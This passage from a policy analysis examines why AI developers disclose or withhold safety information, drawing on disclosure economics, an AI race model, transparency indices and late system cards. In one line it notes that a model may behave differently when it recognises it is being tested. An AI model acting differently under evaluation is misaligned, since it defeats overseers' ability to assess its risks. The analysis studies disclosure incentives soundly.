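| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Speed |

So disclosure keeps companies careful only when it is hard to fake. In this example, a careless company's attempts to fake it must fail more than 55 percent of the time. As faking becomes harder, silence also becomes stronger evidence of carelessness, which gives careful companies more reason to publish.

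The reports have to be even more reliable when there are more rivals. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 0.75 probability of being careful, and one careless company is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all three are careful is only 0.42. To raise that chance above 2/3, the developer would need to be about 87 percent sure of each rival, which means careless companies could succeed in faking a report no more than about 13 percent of the time. Anthropic's condition about "all competitors" is demanding for the same reason.

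The example also assumes that a developer would rather be careful alongside a careful rival than race ahead of it. If being fast alone were worth 5 instead of 3, speed would be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at any probability, so no report could make care worthwhile. Some companies may well see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, and better disclosure will not restrain them unless something else changes what they stand to gain.

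The statements executives made in the autumn of 2026 resemble the kind of report that is easy to fake. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four largest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. Amodei had argued that day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. The quick response suggests that rivals watch one another and dislike looking less responsible. But a company that did not intend to slow down could have made the same statement.

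Anthropic's six-week delay is a stronger signal if it is real, though competitors cannot see its training runs either. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes another promise from the same essay that competitors cannot easily check. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants regulators to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to InfoQ. Like the two lists in Anthropic's policy, these proposals pair a small step the company will take alone with a larger one it wants to take with its rivals.

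The September exchange was more credible on outside evaluators. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to giving them access like that of its employees, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. An evaluator inside a company could make a false report much harder to produce, if the evaluator is free to contradict the company and competitors learn what the evaluator found. American antitrust law is a further obstacle to direct talks between companies, and Amodei has asked for a waiver so that developers can coordinate.

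### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

One result in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) seems to count against disclosure. In the paper's mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the work down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

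When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, the team behind can overtake a leader with safety level s by choosing a level slightly below s − D. Its expected payoff is then about s − D, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. Overtaking is therefore better when s is greater than D/e, so the leader cannot go above that level without giving the other team a reason to overtake. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of a disaster is 60 percent. With the same e and a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

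With two teams, e at 1, and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, the chance of a disaster rises as the teams know more. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of a disaster is about 8 percent. If each team knows both capabilities, it is about 23 percent.

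These averages combine two opposite effects. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. The stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.75 if it knew only its own capability, but only 0.1 once it learned how close the other team was. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, learning this would raise the leader's safety level from 0.75 to 1. Information about capabilities thus makes a leader more cautious when it is far ahead and less cautious when it is barely ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead fits the first case, but Amodei's description of the industry, with companies a few months apart, fits the second.

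The model assumes a single winner and a single choice of safety level, while real companies release many AI systems and can change course between releases. It also leaves out customers, governments and others who might respond to a disclosure. But it shows why information about capabilities and information about safeguards can have different effects.

In the earlier example with e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, racing gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the team behind 0.2. Both would prefer to be completely safe, because the leader would then get 1 and the team behind 0.5. But the team behind could secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect about 0.8. If the leader could see the cut in time to respond, the two would be back in the race and the team behind would get only 0.2, so an agreement to be careful could hold. The teams need information about each other's safeguards,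 because they already know the capabilities.

OpenAI's latest proposal combines the two kinds of information. Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers showing at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate before they go further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning, which is close to Anthropic's: a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, to give the industry a common yardstick. Companies would need a yardstick of this kind to know when a shared limit applies. But if they adopted it without the checks on safeguards, they would mostly learn how close they are to their competitors.

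Choosing who receives each kind of information can reduce this danger. Kolt and colleagues propose giving details of training and deployment only to governments, which would let officials see how close a race is without telling the competitors. The separation can never be complete, because a developer that announces stronger safeguards usually has to say what they are for. When OpenAI announced its new security measures for Astra, it also told every competitor that the model might have reached the Critical threshold.

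## When do companies disclose bad news without being made to?

A company that publishes a worrying test result may lose customers, attract regulators or help its competitors. In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, showed that the company may still be better off publishing, because people would assume something even worse if it kept quiet. Economists call this unravelling, because companies disclose one after another until the whole industry has done so. The result holds only under strict conditions that AI developers often don't meet.

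### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may not lie about the number, but does not have to state it. If a label promises "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so might as well state the true number.

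Suppose three AI developers have safety levels of 90, 60 and 30. Each knows its own level and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders know there is one company at each level, but not which is which. The higher the level they expect a company to have, the more they buy from it or invest in it.

| Who has published | Average level of the silent companies | Who gains by publishing next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | The company at 90 |
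| The company at 90 | 45 | The company at 60 |
| The companies at 90 and 60 | 30 | Nobody |

The company at 60 publishes even though its level is unimpressive, because outsiders would otherwise mistake it for a worse company. The company at 30 can stay silent, but once the others have published, everyone has worked out its level.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion by modelling a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't falsify them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom intended the model to apply to regulated companies and their regulators too.

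Omissions from a system card are hard to detect because a reader who sees ten test results usually cannot tell whether the company ran ten tests or forty.

The claims must also be checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a third party can measure after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A model's score on a public test is somewhat like the diamond's weight, at least if outsiders can repeat the test. A developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's claim.

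Grossman argues that when nobody can easily verify a product's quality, the seller can offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will then doubt the quality of any product sold with less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise accept liability for the damage its models do. But OpenAI's framework concerns harms that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a promise to pay for them is worth little if the company would go bankrupt first.

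### When publishing is expensive

Now suppose publishing lowers a company's payoff by 20, in the same units as the safety levels. If nobody publishes, outsiders value every company at 60. The company at 90 publishes because doing so gets it 70, and outsiders then value the silent companies at 45.

| Company's safety level | What it gets by publishing | What it gets by staying silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
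| 90 | 70 | 45 | Publish |
| 60 | 40 | 45 | Stay silent |
| 30 | 10 | 45 | Stay silent |

The unravelling stops after one step. The company at 60 loses 15 because outsiders confuse it with the company at 30, but it would have to spend 20 to correct them. It therefore stays silent, and outsiders can't tell a mediocre company from a dangerous one.

Another outcome is possible at the same cost. If outsiders already assume that every silent company is at 30, the company at 60 gets 30 by staying silent and 40 by publishing, so it publishes. Whenever the cost is between 15 and 30, either pattern can last. A custom of publishing may therefore be valuable in itself. Once middling companies stop publishing, outsiders have good reason to judge silence less harshly, which gives those companies less reason to start again.

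In 1983 the economist Robert Verrecchia published a general model in which disclosure has a fixed cost, so managers publish results above some threshold and withhold those below it. According to the summary in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001), a higher cost raises the threshold, while more precise information lowers it because withholding a precise result does a company more harm. AI safety tests are often imprecise. A developer therefore loses less by withholding an ambiguous result about biological weapons, like the one Anthropic got from its long laboratory trial, than by withholding a clear one.

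Revealing trade secrets is the standard example of such a cost. A detailed account of a safety test might reveal how a company trains its models or which abilities it expects them to develop next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that this cost is often small. Companies already write much of the relevant information for their own use, and they lose little by publishing what their competitors know. They can also give sensitive material to a government that keeps it secure. The report argues that industry norms are still so immature that companies could disclose more with minimal harm to security or innovation.

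That argument works better for a single document than for everything a company could disclose. Publishing a summary of a finished test may do a developer little harm. But a developer that publishes every result from an unreleased model shows its competitors how far ahead it is, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model shows why even the public might sometimes prefer that those results stay private.

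The security risks of disclosure differ from its other drawbacks because they fall partly on other people. If a developer describes an unrepaired software flaw that its model found, criminals may use the description. Bommasani and colleagues would let developers discuss risks publicly in general terms but have them report specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. OpenAI did roughly this when it withheld the names of the products that GPT-6 Astra had broken into.

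The cost of revealing a flaw usually falls once somebody repairs it. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu notes that the threshold for disclosure falls with the cost, which could help explain why companies report some information late. A developer that withholds a detail only for security reasons should be willing to publish it after the repair, so continued silence would need another explanation.

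### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

A company can also conceal a bad test result by staying silent if outsiders don't know whether it ran the test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) sets out two theories of why managers withhold information even when competitors could not profit from it. In one, managers can keep quiet about bad news because investors are not sure that they have any information, and so cannot confidently interpret silence as bad news.

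The three safety levels show how much this can help a weak company. Imagine 60 companies, 20 at each level, and suppose that half the companies at each level have no test results. Publishing is free again. The tested companies at 90 and 60 publish. The ten tested companies at 30 keep quiet and blend in with the 30 untested ones, whose average level is 60. The average of all 40 silent companies is

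(30 × 60 + 10 × 30) / 40 = 52.5

A company that knows it is at 30 therefore gets 52.5 by staying silent. Outsiders are behaving rationally, since most silent companies have nothing to report. If only a tenth of the companies were untested, a silent company would get only 37.5.

Inconclusive tests also make it easier for a company to hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing after bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Inconclusive tests are common in AI and often nobody's fault. A test may be too easy for a new model, or the model may behave differently because it recognises the test.

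A developer can make omissions easier to notice by naming its tests in advance and then reporting whether it ran each one, even if it has to keep some scores private. This is a practical reason for a safety framework to name specific tests, since a general promise to "evaluate" dangerous abilities leaves readers unsure what is missing.

Being able to hide results also affects whether a company tests at all. In the example with half the companies untested, a company that does not know its level does best by testing in private. It will publish a result of 90 or 60 and hide a result of 30, which gives it 67.5 on average, compared with 52.5 if it does not test. If a bad result always came out, and a court made the company pay a further 30 for having known about it, the average would fall to 50 and the company would do better not to test. Punishing companies for what they knew can therefore discourage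 testing unless somebody also requires it.

### Readers who do not assume the worst

People may fail to draw the right conclusion from a company's silence, even when the company plainly has the information and could release it for free. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. The sender could not lie. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

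In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should show it. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess generously, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. For example, if only senders with a 1 or a 2 hide their numbers, and the two are equally common, the average hidden number is 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 gives both kinds of sender a reason to hide.

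The dependence on feedback is a problem for AI safety. Customers quickly learn whether a model writes good code, but they may never learn that the developer left out an alarming result on biological weapons, so they have little chance to become more sceptical. Regulators and professional investors should do better than participants in laboratory experiments, but they rarely get such feedback either.

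Large companies act as if staying silent about AI risks does them little harm. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of AI risk. Of the largest 100 companies, 32 percent acknowledged none. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimated the share at 62 percent. Almost no company mentioned some of the risks that experts had judged most severe, such as racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Among developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

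Some of these companies may have thought a risk irrelevant to their business, and Saeri and colleagues note that a company can manage a risk without disclosing it. The sample also omits several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed. Still, if investors routinely assumed the worst, a company would have a strong reason to at least say it had considered the risk.

A simpler reason customers may ignore silence is that the risk falls mostly on other people. The people who buy Grossman's apples intend to eat them, so they care what is in the box, but most of the people an AI-assisted attack would harm have no contract with the developer. A business choosing between two models may care a lot about accuracy and price and very little about a small increase in the risk to everyone else, so it may buy a model even if it understands what a missing safety report suggests.

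In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, everyone agrees which products are better, but an alarming test of an AI model's abilities can be both bad news and an advertisement. When Astra broke into a browser, safety researchers worried, but security firms also learned that the model might be useful to them. Weak safeguards have no such appeal, so developers may publish frightening results about what their models can do while saying much less about how well they control them. Wang and colleagues found this pattern among the companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments.

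### Lawsuits and federal inquiries

Legal risk mainly discourages companies from disclosing bad news. An incident report can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a published promise can support a claim that the company deceived people. Bommasani and colleagues expect that disclosure, with independent checks, would reduce the legal risk for developers with strong safety practices and leave those with suspect practices most vulnerable. If so, legal risk further encourages disclosure by the safest companies and discourages it by the least safe.

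The courts can make concealment expensive too, though often very late. American tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful while they publicly emphasised doubt. Lawsuits eventually exposed this, and the four largest companies settled with the states in 1998. Bommasani and colleagues cite estimates of $200 billion to $240 billion for the payments due in the first 25 years. Researchers had first found strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer back in the 1950s, and the companies went on selling cigarettes for decades before the settlement.

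The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs.

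These inquiries could increase or reduce disclosure. A company that expects investigators to read its incident reports may write fewer, or phrase them more vaguely. But a company gains less by hiding a document from the public if investigators can demand it anyway. The commission's power over deceptive practices also supports one of the conditions for unravelling, because outsiders can draw conclusions from silence only if companies rarely lie in what they disclose. The inquiries are not evidence that either company has become more secretive.

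### What laboratory staff said in 2024

Employees can undo the advantage that Dye described, because they know whether a result exists. On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after the Seoul summit, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

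"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, said that these companies had substantial private information about their models' abilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of various risks, along with "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Companies then had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories doubted that every company would volunteer it.

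They also explained why staff did not speak out themselves. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, and ordinary whistleblower protections covered illegal acts, while many of the dangers they had in mind were not illegal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release may create a serious risk without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection.

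Staff could face considerable financial pressure to stay quiet. Quartz reported that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given up his equity in OpenAI to be free to criticise the company. The letter asked companies to tolerate open criticism and stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks. It also asked them to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that staff should try a confidential route first if an adequate one existed.

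OpenAI replied that employees already had an anonymous hotline and sessions with the board, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. It added that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors and mentioned countries trying to overtake the United States in AI. These concerns are a reasonable argument for restricting technical details, but a poor one for preventing a former employee from saying that the company skipped a test.

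The letter is good evidence that obstacles to disclosure existed in 2024, because the signatories knew the incentives from the inside and some of them took a personal risk to describe them. It is weak evidence of how much the companies were hiding, since the signatories chose to speak, most came from a single company, and they did not identify a particular result that anyone had concealed.

### What happened in other industries

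The American chemical industry has tried something close to a voluntary safety framework. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the factories of member and non-member companies, adjusting for size, industry and the toxicity of what they released. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

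King and Lenox attributed the problem to the lack of explicit penalties for members that did not improve. Companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without improving, much as the company at 30 benefits when outsiders confuse it with better ones. King and Lenox could detect this only because a law required factories to publish their emissions. No comparable public record exists for the risks that AI safety frameworks address.

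Since the late 1980s, a US law has required factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed chemical they release to the Toxics Release Inventory, which sets no limits on those releases. In *Pollution as News*, James Hamilton (1995) found that companies named in the first published data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Investors evidently learned something they had not inferred from the companies' silence. Over roughly the next decade, reported releases fell by almost half.

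Researchers disagree about how much of that fall was real and how much the inventory caused. Factories often estimate their own releases, so they can report an improvement by changing how they estimate. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large declines that companies had reported. Congress also tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990, which makes the effect of publicity hard to isolate.

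The evidence from Britain is cleaner. Since 2013, companies listed there have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Saeri and colleagues cite research by Benedikt Downar and others (2021) that found the companies then cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar European companies. The comparison helps rule out Europe-wide changes, though not every other British policy. Many of the large installations in the study already had to report verified emissions under the European Union's carbon market. This suggests that putting emissions figures where investors will see them can matter even when specialists could already find them.

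Fossil fuel companies behaved much worse when nobody required them to publish. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later modeled global warming accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuel use, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

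However, people do not always act on a problem once it is disclosed. Researchers had written publicly about the internet's poor security for years before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program infected between 5 and 10 percent of connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student but left much of the underlying weakness in place. Bommasani and colleagues also describe successful rules on pesticides, building design and seat belts, but those rules required specific tests or precautions. They are therefore better evidence that an industry can prosper under regulation than that it will disclose bad news voluntarily.

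Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They also note that people can largely protect themselves through their own choices about tobacco and seat belts, and that a government can regulate both within its borders. But nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole, and a model developed in one country can cause harm in another.

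A bigger difficulty is that AI risks are harder to measure than emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whichever company emits it, so investors can compare companies and follow each one from year to year. AI developers have no such unit for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, and the tests they use go out of date as models improve. A disclosure rule that reduced emissions by making them easy to compare might achieve much less in AI if each developer reported results from different tests.

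Outsiders could study smoking and climate change without help from tobacco and oil companies. Doctors could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, and scientists could measure the atmosphere. Independent researchers can test a released AI model to some extent, but they cannot examine one that a company uses only internally, and they may not even know it exists.

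## How much do developers disclose, and is it rising or falling?

Developers readily publish what their models can do, but they publish much less about how they built them, how dangerous they might be and how well the safeguards work. The best-known measure of their openness fell from an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though about two thirds of that fall came from scoring a different set of companies. In 2025, developers also published system cards late or not at all for several important models. The cards became longer in 2026, but not necessarily more informative.

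### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt for many purposes. Since 2023, a team of university researchers has scored the companies that build such models on how much they tell the public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, each on its flagship model.

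The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as the number of users and the company's rules against misuse. For example, a company earns the point for risk evaluation only if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

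Seven companies answered the questions themselves. For the other six, the team searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreed on 89 percent of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A high score therefore partly reflects the effort a company put into the exercise.

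| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

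Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15 percent of the available points on average. They earned 25 percent for disclosing how much people use their models and for what, 26 percent for computing power, and 29 percent for who uses the models and what effects they have.

The average score on risks, the subject closest to safety frameworks, was 32 percent. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results on time, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorised answers.

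The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them and prefer a supplier that answers. Consumers have less use for such details. The three companies' high scores fit the idea that companies disclose more when the people reading the disclosures also bear the risk.

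IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but OpenAI or Google might have more to lose by doing so. IBM put the cost of building one of its models at about $10 million, so its answers give away few secrets that a leading developer would want. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most. The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

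### Is the fall real?

The 17-point fall combines changes at individual companies with changes in which companies were included. Comparing the scores of the nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions separates these two effects.

| Companies included | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Only the nine that stayed, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
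| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The nine and four newcomers, in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 points, and they included the previous year's winner, the group behind the open model StarCoder. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Adding them made the index more representative of the industry, but none of them had a 2024 score, so their results can't show a decline.

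Even the six-point fall among the nine is hard to interpret, because the questions changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. Many became stricter. In earlier editions a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose points by publishing the same information as before. A few changes made points easier to earn. Companies now had to disclose only the five largest sources of each kind of data, for example, and often got credit for saying they lacked a figure and naming the supplier that had it.

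The method of collecting answers also changed for two of the nine companies. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers compiled the 2025 reports for them. Among the seven companies that wrote their own both times, the average fell by only about two points, because large gains at IBM and Writer partly offset losses at the other five, including OpenAI and Meta.

The rise from 37 to 58 the year before also needs careful interpretation. The questions stayed the same, but the team asked companies for information instead of searching for what was already public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers supplied previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The researchers then published it, so the public did learn more. But much of the improvement came from companies filling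 in a questionnaire, and some came from companies simply confirming that they had not paid people to produce training data.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports then fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere, all signatories of the Seoul commitments, were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another said that it did not consider itself an AI developer.

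The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that began withholding information they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data but later withheld it. Other cases bear more directly on safety. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detected abuse and when it warned, suspended or banned users, while its 2025 card for o3 gave much less detail. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it wanted Llama 2 to avoid, but published no similar list for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4 at all.

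Disclosure therefore probably fell between 2024 and 2025 at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, whose scores dropped by 29, 37 and 14 points. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost two to six points, which the stricter questions could explain. The longer trend looks better. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 points in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, when the test was hardest. The team had published no 2026 edition by early December 2026, so the index doesn't cover any model released since mid-2025.

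### What the index leaves out

IBM leads the index, yet at the end of 2025 it was one of the few Seoul signatories without a framework for severe risks. A company earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, regardless of whether they are sensible or what it must do when a model crosses one. Most of the index's 100 points cover other topics, such as data, energy and terms of use. These matter to copyright holders or customers but reveal little about whether a company keeps its safety promises.

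In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. The team published all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and its reasoning, so readers can check the judgements.

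Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between the median and this combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20 percent versus 75 percent. A company can adopt an audit committee or a risk officer, as banks do, without any new science. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reached only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

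Several important criteria had very low scores almost everywhere:

- Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.
- Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.
- The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail.
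- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.
- Plans for preventing people from losing control of an AI system mostly described research the company hoped to do.

The percentages depend heavily on the standard. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had also led the work on the risk management model behind its criteria. A young industry was bound to do badly when measured against the practices of nuclear engineers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage and that a company's documents may not reflect its practice. A careless company that copied good paragraphs could outscore a careful one with a short framework.

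Their findings about wording are more robust because they do not depend on the exact scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". If a framework says only that a company may consider a pause, no system card can show that the company broke its promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions.

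### Late, thin and missing system cards

Neither study covers timing in much detail, which matters because a test result is most useful before millions of people start using a model. The companies at Seoul promised to report publicly on what their models could do and to explain whether outsiders had helped test them, but they set no deadline. Four cases show how companies have used the freedom to choose when to report.

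| Model and release date | What the company published | Its explanation | What outsiders could not assess meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25, 2025 | A short model card about three weeks later | The release was "experimental" | Whether Google had tested for severe risks, and what it found |
| GPT-4.1, April 14, 2025 | No system card; some safety results in May | It was not a frontier model | Whether its stronger coding skills brought new risks |
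| Grok 4, July 9, 2025 | A model card on August 20 | An adviser said that xAI had run tests | The results of those tests |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | A seven-page card, largely referring to older ones | It added no meaningful new capabilities relevant to severe risks | The evidence for that comparison |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro case drew the most criticism. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, notes in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that anyone could use the model for free from the first day, and that Google published nothing about safety testing at the time. On April 3, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called the omission an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the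 US government and at international summits.

Google's explanation is partly reasonable, because a company may want people to try a model before it settles on the final version, and a card for an unfinished model soon goes out of date. But the danger depends on who can use the model, not on the company's plans for it, and anyone could use this one even though it was labeled "experimental". A developer can also publish a card on the day of release and revise it later, as OpenAI did when it corrected the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026.

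Fortune quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". According to Dataconomy (2025), policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that so little information, published so late, made it impossible to verify Google's public commitments. Another critic, Thomas Woodside, pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Outsiders had therefore gone about ten months without new results while Google kept releasing models. Google had also not yet published a report on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

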